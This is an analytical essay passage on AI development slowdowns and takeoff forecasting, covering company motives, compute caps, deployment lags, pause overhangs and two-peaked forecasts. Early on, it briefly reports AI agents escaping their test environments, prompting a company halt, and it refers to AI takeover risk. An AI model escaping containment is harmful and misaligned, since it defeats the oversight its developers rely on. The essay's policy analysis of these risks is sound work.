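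### Why did the companies call for a slowdown?

The simplest explanation is that the executives were frightened. They had seen agents break out of their test environments that summer. Altman gave up a chance to raise a lot of money that year. Eight days after the calls, OpenAI halted some of its most important work following another escape. Anthropic let evaluators in without waiting for its rivals. This doesn't prove that fear was the only motive, but a company that cared only about appearances could have done less.

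Others see the calls as a way to protect the companies that are already ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. It had made a profit for two consecutive quarters and was preparing to sell shares. An article from The Conversation, republished by EconoTimes as *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), suggests that a voluntary slowdown might also delay stricter laws, such as Senator Bernie Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligence. It also suggests that expensive safety standards and limits on chip exports could stop smaller and Chinese competitors from catching up.

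The argument about laws is persuasive because the calls came less than two months before congressional elections in which AI had become an issue. A dispute in October also gave critics some support. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about Anthropic's draft legislation, which they said would make it harder to stop a dangerous model. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

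The EconoTimes article's suggestion that companies wanted an excuse for stalled progress is less convincing, because METR's autumn assessment pointed to faster progress at Anthropic. Protecting a lead also doesn't explain why Musk agreed, though he may have hoped to catch up while the leaders slowed down. If the slowdown suited both the leaders and a company trying to catch up, it was not purely a way to keep others out.

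A third possibility is that the companies wanted to slow down together but none of them wanted to go first. Semafor reported in February that the heads of both Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no single company could slow development without regulators' involvement. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a comment on the July statement that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". In a trust game, a public call can make each company more confident that its rivals will restrain themselves. That would explain why three competitors endorsed Amodei's essay within hours.

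These explanations are compatible. An executive can fear AI, want rivals to slow down too and prefer rules that suit the company. But the explanations predict different behaviour when coordination fails. A company motivated by fear should still take some steps alone, even when they put it at a disadvantage. A company that was mainly protecting its position should support rules that burden others more than itself. A company in a trust game should wait to see what its rivals do and then match them.

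By early December the evidence favoured an explanation that combined fear with the need for coordination. Anthropic postponed a training run without a promise from anyone else, which partly meets Sacks's challenge, but its steps were small and it called them experiments. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company planned a policy framework on the pace of research by mid-January 2027, four months after chief executive Dario Amodei's first essay. That is slow for a company that expected serious danger within 6 to 12 months, although Amodei published an outline of possible legislation in November.

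### Could American companies slow down without China?

Amodei accepts that American companies can slow down only to a limited extent on their own. He argues that if they slow down by more than their lead over Chinese developers, projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party will pull ahead and endanger national security.

This limit is tight. Suppose that Chinese developers are eight months behind and advance as fast as American developers would without restraint. If the Americans stop completely, they lose their lead after eight months. If they go at half speed, they lose it after 16 months, having made eight months' worth of progress. A gentler slowdown lasts longer, but in either case they have delayed their own AI by eight months when they lose the lead.

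The limit would be looser if Chinese developers made some of their progress by copying American models, because slower American progress would then slow Chinese progress too. Restricting Chinese developers' supply of chips could also lengthen the American lead, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep export controls.

Lifland (2026), writing for the AI Futures Project in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, accepts the same limit but concludes that an agreement with China is probably necessary. He thinks that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is much shorter than that. He reads Amodei's November essay as implying that domestic measures could be enough, since Amodei writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small" and says little about international coordination.

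Amodei and Lifland disagree mainly about how long safety work will take. Amodei wrote in September that even an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. Lifland doubts that researchers are only a year or two from knowing with high confidence how to align superintelligent AI, even with help from AI itself. If the lead is less than a year, a slowdown by American companies would not be enough to meet even Amodei's target without something more, such as a longer lead or an agreement.

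They also disagree about what to do first. Amodei opposes a pause and wants companies to slow down while the US government negotiates. He has suggested starting with an agreement not to use AI for obviously dangerous purposes such as making biological weapons. Agreeing to test models before release would be harder, and agreeing to a speed limit on recursive self-improvement would be harder still. He thinks slowing from extremely fast to somewhat fast progress would give up little strategic advantage.

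Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to convince China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to reach an agreement. He would resume development only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing the lead. China's reaction in September gives little sign that a pause would convince it, but Guo was responding to an essay that described China as a danger, not to an actual pause. If talks failed, the time left for a later slowdown would depend on the size of the lead. With an eight-month lead, a three-month pause for talks would leave five months.

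## How much would restraint change a takeoff forecast?

The delays and pauses that AI companies adopted in 2026 would move a takeoff forecast by weeks or a few months. A strict limit on computing power for capability research might move it by about a year, and slower growth in computing power could delay later milestones by much more. If developers might either race or hold back, the forecast's likely dates fall into two groups, and the average date may fall outside both.

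### A year from a 15% cap

Larsen and Dean want AI companies to publish audited accounts of how they use their chips, and to use fewer of them for making AI more capable. They "roughly estimate" that capping capability research at 15% of a company's computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion (the burst of progress they expect once AI does most AI research) by a year. In their example, capability research starts at 64% of a company's computing power, so the cap removes about three-quarters of the computing power used for that research.

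The AI Futures Project, which published the proposal, had tested similar limits in August with its AI Futures Model. It used two of its forecasters' median inputs to compare a full-speed run with one in which limits began once AI could fully automate coding. A delay calculated this way depends on the rest of the model as well as on the limits, particularly on how soon the explosion would have come without them.

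A calculation by hand gives a similar answer. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses this formula:

speed of software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research computing power)^0.45

Capping research at 15% of a company's computing power, down from 64%, leaves it with 23% of its research computing power. If its labour stays the same, software progresses at 52% of its former speed, and work that would have taken 13 months takes 25. The cap would therefore delay the explosion by a year if it was otherwise due in early 2028, which is within the range of dates in the project's own November forecast.

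But AIs that do research run on the same chips. If the cap reduced all research labour as much as computing power, progress would fall to 23% of its former speed, and work that takes less than four months at full speed would take a year longer. A cap on chips therefore slows research more when AI does more of the research. Tadepalli also argues that AI's help accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, compared with METR's estimate of 80%, because the company was using more computing power too. That makes limits on computing power look more effective.

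Cheating would shorten the delay. Larsen and Dean think thorough auditing could keep the error in a company's account of its computing use to about 6%, even if the company tried hard to deceive the auditors. If that means 6% of all its computing power, the company could be using 21% for capability research instead of 15%. In the calculation with constant labour, the delay would then fall from 12 months to between eight and nine.

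Larsen and Dean think a one-year delay is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use the year to set up something more durable. A longer delay would probably need other countries to join. The AI Futures Project estimates that America leads China by four to eight months, but that China would take about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because China learns so much from their models and algorithms. It concludes that domestic restraint can gain at most about a year, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades.

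### Slower growth costs more than a single cut

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, studied how AI capability would grow if computing power grew more slowly. They measured capability by time horizon, the length of software task (in the time it takes a person) that AI can complete with a given reliability. From 2019 to 2025, the time horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months, while computing power grew at a steady rate.

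Their model has two parts. Time horizon depends on effective compute, and algorithms improve as developers spend more computing power on experiments, though improvements may get harder to find. If both trends have been steady, it follows that

growth rate of time horizon = constant × growth rate of research computing power

Halving the growth rate of computing power would therefore halve the growth rate of time horizon, which would double every 14 months instead of every seven.

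Whitfill and colleagues applied this to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows after about 2028. AI that can do month-long tasks at 50% reliability then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress towards them happens after growth has slowed.

The slowdown in this example comes from spending plans rather than restraint, but a cap that slowed the growth of computing power would have the same effect. A cap on the share of computing power used for research works differently, because the permitted amount still grows with the total. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, a single cut eventually delays every later milestone by as long as computing power takes to grow back. Recovering from 15% to the equivalent of 64% requires 4.3-fold growth. That takes just over a year if computing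 power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, and about a year and a half at the 2.6-fold annual growth in METR's model. Larsen and Dean's one-year estimate is therefore plausible even without the feedback from AI researchers.

The paper leaves out that feedback by assuming that computing power is the only limit on research. This assumption rules out an explosion driven by software alone, and the researchers say their forecasts would apply only until one began. They also estimate that if human labour mattered too, and staff kept growing at the recent rate, halving the growth of computing power would reduce the growth of time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

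They also tested the theory on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 model families, each trained with similar methods but different amounts of computing power. Time horizon rose with computing power roughly as the theory predicts, but levelled off somewhat for the largest models. The researchers do not consider this decisive. The specific dates also deserve less weight now that AI has begun to speed up research. The distinction between a single cut and slower growth is more useful than the dates, because it determines whether a forecaster should add a fixed delay or one that gets longer with each milestone.

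### What a few weeks of waiting would do

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) estimates the total delay from Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses a new model to improve later ones. He supposes that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement from the point where Anthropic can no longer stop its AI. The waits would then total 84 days. He had earlier compared Amodei's plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour in fog near the Grand Canyon, but now thinks 85 would have been more accurate than 50.

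Even 84 days is probably too long a delay to use in a forecast. Häggström assumes that nothing advances during a wait, but Anthropic's staff can continue capability research with the previous model. He also acknowledges that six generations may be an overestimate. On the same assumptions, Amodei's proposed legal minimum of 60 to 90 days would add 12 to 18 months, comparable to the 15% cap. Häggström objects that Anthropic will not adopt the longer wait until its rivals have to. He thinks a company on course to destroy the world should delay that outcome unconditionally.

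Lags and caps also add time at different stages. According to the AI Futures Project, capping AI research at a constant share of computing power adds most of its delay while AI is still relatively weak, whereas a lag on the models used for research adds more of its delay later. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (Lifland and Dean, 2026) slightly favours caps but describes a combination as ideal, because the cap works immediately and the lag has more effect in the long term. A forecaster who knows only the total delay could therefore be wrong about when takeoff starts and how long it lasts.

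Some ways of making AI safer would not change takeoff dates. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that moves computing power from customers to safety research without slowing capability research. In the model, this lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, which is within one percentage point of the chance under the best rule tested that also slows capability research. The result depends on guesses about how productive safety research is, but it shows why the length of a delay is a poor measure of how much safer a policy makes takeoff.

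### When a pause backfires

During a pause in training, chip makers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better algorithms, but developers cannot use these to train a stronger model. This unused potential is called an overhang. When the pause ends, developers can use it all at once, so progress is then faster than it would have been without the pause.

The article *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?* explains how this could make a pause counterproductive. It assumes a critical window, a range of capabilities in which preparation is most useful. AI in this range is advanced enough to help with safety research and to show researchers the problems they will face, but is not yet very dangerous. A pause that ends before AI reaches this window can produce a burst of progress that moves developers through the window faster.

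The article sketches curves without giving numbers, so the numbers below are invented. Suppose developers would enter the window after 24 months and leave it after 36. They pause for six months, then advance at 1.5 times the normal speed for eight months, which recovers four of the six lost months.

| Policy | Months before the window | Months in the window | Month of leaving it |
|---|---|---|---|
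| No pause | 24 | 12 | 36 |
| Six-month pause from month 12 | 26 | 12 | 38 |
| Six-month pause from month 18 | 28 | 10 | 38 |
| Six-month pause just before the window | 30 | 8 | 38 |
| Half speed throughout the window | 24 | 24 | 48 |

All three pauses delay the end of the window by two months, but the first leaves the time in the window unchanged and the last removes a third of it. A forecast of the end date alone would not show this difference.

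Whether a pause is worthwhile depends on how useful earlier time is compared with later time. The pause from month 18 adds four months before the window and removes two inside it, so it does more harm than good if a month before the window is worth less than half as much as a month inside it. For the pause just before the window, the cutoff is two-thirds. If developers recovered all the lost ground, a pause would only exchange later time for earlier time, so it would do more harm than good whenever the later time was more valuable.

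Slowing down throughout the window avoids this problem, so the article recommends it. It recommends limiting all research computing power rather than just large training runs, because final training runs use only about a tenth of that power and pausing them would leave most algorithm research untouched. But a long slowdown has drawbacks. As the overhang grows, the forbidden capabilities become cheaper to reach, so more people can reach them and cheating becomes more rewarding. A long slowdown also gives thieves more time to steal the models, and the time is wasted if nobody uses it to prepare.

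An overhang can also change the mix of resources at the start of takeoff. Suppose takeoff begins at 1,000 units of effective compute, which is algorithm quality multiplied by computing power. One developer might reach that level with an algorithm quality of 50 and 20 units of computing power. If algorithm research stopped for a while as chips accumulated, the developer might instead reach it with an algorithm quality of 25 and 40 units of computing power. Its AI would be no more capable, but the developer could have more chips for running AI researchers and more algorithmic improvements left to find. Takeoff would start later and then probably go faster. This risk would be greatest in a pause that stopped research but not chip purchases.

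How much lost ground developers would recover is uncertain. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* argues that AI progress on balance encourages further progress, so a pause also prevents some of the gains that would have followed from earlier ones. That makes full recovery less likely. A burst of catch-up progress also requires the restriction to end suddenly, or people to get round it. A cap that rises gradually would spread the catch-up over a longer period.

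Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI development and resuming later from a worse position would be a blunder. One reason he has given is that there is currently little overhang of computing power. *Contra Leicht on AI pauses* replies that his argument treats a pause as a fresh draw from a fixed set of possible futures. A takeoff model can avoid that assumption by tracking chips and algorithms through the pause and using them to calculate the burst of progress afterward.

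The largest overhang would probably follow the collapse of a long international agreement. The AI Futures Project warns that the unused chips could then cause a very fast takeoff. Its *AI 2040* plan includes what it calls mutually assured compute destruction to discourage anyone from leaving the agreement. A simulation that allows an agreement to collapse should start the next stage of takeoff with the accumulated chips.

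### Could fast progress slow itself down?

Anton Leicht argues in *Homeostatic AI Progress*, an essay he wrote soon after *AI 2027* appeared, that the faster AI advances, the more resistance it creates. He calls this homeostasis, by analogy with the way a body keeps its temperature steady. He expects resistance from three sources:

- Companies that grow extremely quickly have to run a large business as well as do research, and may lose the culture that made them inventive.
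- Useful AI attracts customers, who need chips that developers would otherwise use for research. Since new chip factories take years to build, the supply for any year is mostly settled long before.
- Sudden change frightens people. Leicht contrasts the violent reaction to the automation of weaving with the milder response to the slower automation of farming.

By the test used earlier, most of this is not restraint, because developers would go faster if they could. A forecaster should model it separately to avoid counting the same delay twice. It could still have a larger effect than voluntary caution.

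Friction stabilises progress only if it grows with speed. Suppose that help from AI would double the speed of progress every six months. If friction always halved the speed, developers would reach each speed six months later, but progress would keep accelerating. Now suppose that friction rises with speed until, at four times today's pace, it cancels the acceleration completely:

growth rate of speed = 1.39 per year × (1 − speed / 4)

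Speed then settles at four times today's level. Capability continues to rise at that pace, so takeoff becomes longer without stopping.

Friction also has to respond quickly. If it depends on the speed of progress a year earlier, speed in this example peaks at almost seven times today's level before it falls. If the delay is more than about 14 months, speed swings indefinitely between rapid progress and near standstill. Public reaction may well be that slow, since people have to notice what has changed, organise and persuade politicians before they can affect research.

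Evidence from 2026 suggests that competition for chips is a weaker constraint than Leicht expected. When demand for Astra exceeded OpenAI's capacity in September, the company turned away new subscribers to its most expensive plan. A developer that is short of chips can therefore limit customers' access to keep chips for research. Developers cannot do this indefinitely, because they need revenue and have to show investors that AI is useful. For this reason, Leicht doubts that development could continue for long without deployment. But a fast takeoff might require only a few months without deployment.

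Public backlash can be a powerful but irregular restraint. Leicht predicts in a later essay that if politicians have no better plan, they will shut down a company or two, ban new releases or tell chief executives that recursive self-improvement is illegal. In a simulation, this would be a sudden intervention that becomes more likely as progress speeds up. A ban on releases might even leave more computing power for research.

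AI may also remove the frictions it creates. Leicht considered this possibility but doubted that a shortage of engineers was holding research back. He acknowledged that readers who expect a software-driven explosion might not be persuaded. METR's finding that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research strengthens their objection.

Longer lead times for larger projects are another source of delay. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about a year between starting a project and using the result. This would delay a trillion-dollar cluster of chips from about 2030 to about 2035. Longer lead times slow the growth of computing power but would do little to slow a takeoff in which better algorithms ran on existing chips.

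Homeostasis seems most plausible if takeoff takes many years, because chip shortages and politics then have time to affect research. If takeoff takes about a year, the same frictions would more likely cause delays and occasional sudden stops.

### A forecast with two peaks

At moderate levels of danger, the same developers might either race or pace, depending on what they expect of each other. The numbers in the following example are invented for illustration and come from no published forecast. Suppose that racing would reach a milestone in one year and pacing in two, and that there is a 70% chance of racing. The average is

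0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 years

Someone who prepared for the milestone to arrive in 1.3 years would be ready more than three months late if developers raced and eight months early if they paced.

Adding some uncertainty to each path does not make the average date much more likely. If each date has a standard deviation of about two months, the milestone has only about a 6% chance of arriving between 1.2 and 1.4 years from now, compared with about 35% for between 0.9 and 1.1 years. The median is about 13 months, which is close to the racing date and does not show that there is a second peak.

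The two peaks also change how a forecaster should update on news. If a joint announcement raised the chance of pacing from 30% to 60%, the average would move from 1.3 to 1.6 years, but the peaks' dates would stay the same. A technical breakthrough might move both peaks earlier without changing their relative size. Publishing only the average would hide this difference.

The peaks may be hard to see on a chart. They merge into one if the date on each path has a standard deviation of six months or more, and the uncertainty in real forecasts is often larger than that. Developers can also race for a while before they pause, which adds some outcomes between the peaks. Forecasters should therefore publish a date and a probability for each path, even if the combined curve has only one peak.

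### Why past restraint may be a poor guide

A modeller could try to estimate a response rule from the halts of 2026. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas explained why such estimates can fail, an argument now called the Lucas critique. A pattern in past data reflects the choices people made under the conditions of the time, so it can break down when a new policy changes those conditions. For example, inflation and unemployment had often moved in opposite directions, so governments seemed able to lower unemployment by accepting higher inflation. Once workers and companies expected the higher inflation, they built it into wages and prices, and the trade-off disappeared.

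The critique applies to AI companies because their incentives are likely to change so much during takeoff. OpenAI's two-week halt shows what the company did when halting meant giving up two weeks of progress at the research speed of the time. If research later goes ten times as fast, the same halt will give up ten times as much progress. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, doubling the top speed can make firms race at a level of danger where they previously paced, even though their goals have not changed, and a rule fitted to their earlier behaviour would still predict pacing.

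Restraint could also increase during a takeoff. Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) suggests that political will to restrain AI might change dramatically as AI transforms the world. A government that refused a slowdown in 2026 might demand one after a disaster or a wave of job losses.

Forecasts can change behaviour too. If people believe a forecast of an intelligence explosion in 2027, they may slow AI development and so make the forecast wrong. A forecast that companies will restrain themselves could instead speed it up, if legislators conclude that they need not act. A published rule for when a company will pause also helps its rivals plan when to speed up.

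Following Lucas's critique, a forecaster would model what developers want and recalculate their behaviour under each new policy. The game-theoretic models in earlier sections take this approach, so their predictions change sensibly with speed, danger and monitoring, which a fixed rule's cannot. But nobody has measured how much executives fear a disaster or value being first, and the companies do not behave exactly like the rational firms in these models. I would use both methods. The observed halts are a reasonable guide to the next few months, and a model of incentives is more useful once AI has changed the speed of research or governments have changed the rules. If the two methods give very different near-term forecasts, the forecaster has probably misjudged either what developers want or why they stopped.

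### Is restraint too political to model?

Forecasters have some good reasons to leave restraint out. It may be hard to predict, since it could depend on one election or on a conversation between a few chief executives. Forecasters may also predict a slowdown because they want one. And when a forecast combines technology and politics in a single date that proves wrong, it is hard to tell which of them the forecaster misjudged.

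But a forecast that leaves out restraint assumes there will be none. When someone uses the forecast to plan for the real future, that assumption is also a political prediction, and after the halts of 2026 it is not an especially cautious one.

The better objection is that a single combined forecast hides its political assumption about restraint. Forecasters can address this by publishing a no-slowdown forecast alongside it. A legislator deciding whether to require a slowdown needs the no-slowdown forecast, while a school or hospital planning for the next few years needs the combined one. Readers should also be able to change the assumptions about restraint separately from the technical ones.

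### The least that a usable model needs

A takeoff model doesn't have to represent every executive and minister. A usable one would need at least:

- the capability of the best model inside each leading company, recorded separately from what its rivals can see
- an estimate of the safety threshold, with a wide range and a rate at which safety work raises it
- a response rule with a realistic delay, and a chance that the developer misses the danger or resumes too early
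- at least two developers who react to each other, and a chance that one openly abandons restraint
- separate effects for caps, waits, sandboxing and pauses, since some slow research and others mostly slow sales
- stocks of chips and algorithms that keep growing during a pause
- a chance of sudden government intervention that depends on what has happened in the simulation
- a way to switch restraint off, so that anyone can compare the result with an ordinary forecast

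The last item also provides a check on the model, which should reproduce the ordinary forecast when restraint is switched off. Before anyone uses the model for later years, it should also be run with restraint switched on to see whether it produces halts about as frequent and as long as those seen in 2026. Passing this second test would be only weak evidence for the model, because few halts are known and many rules could reproduce them.
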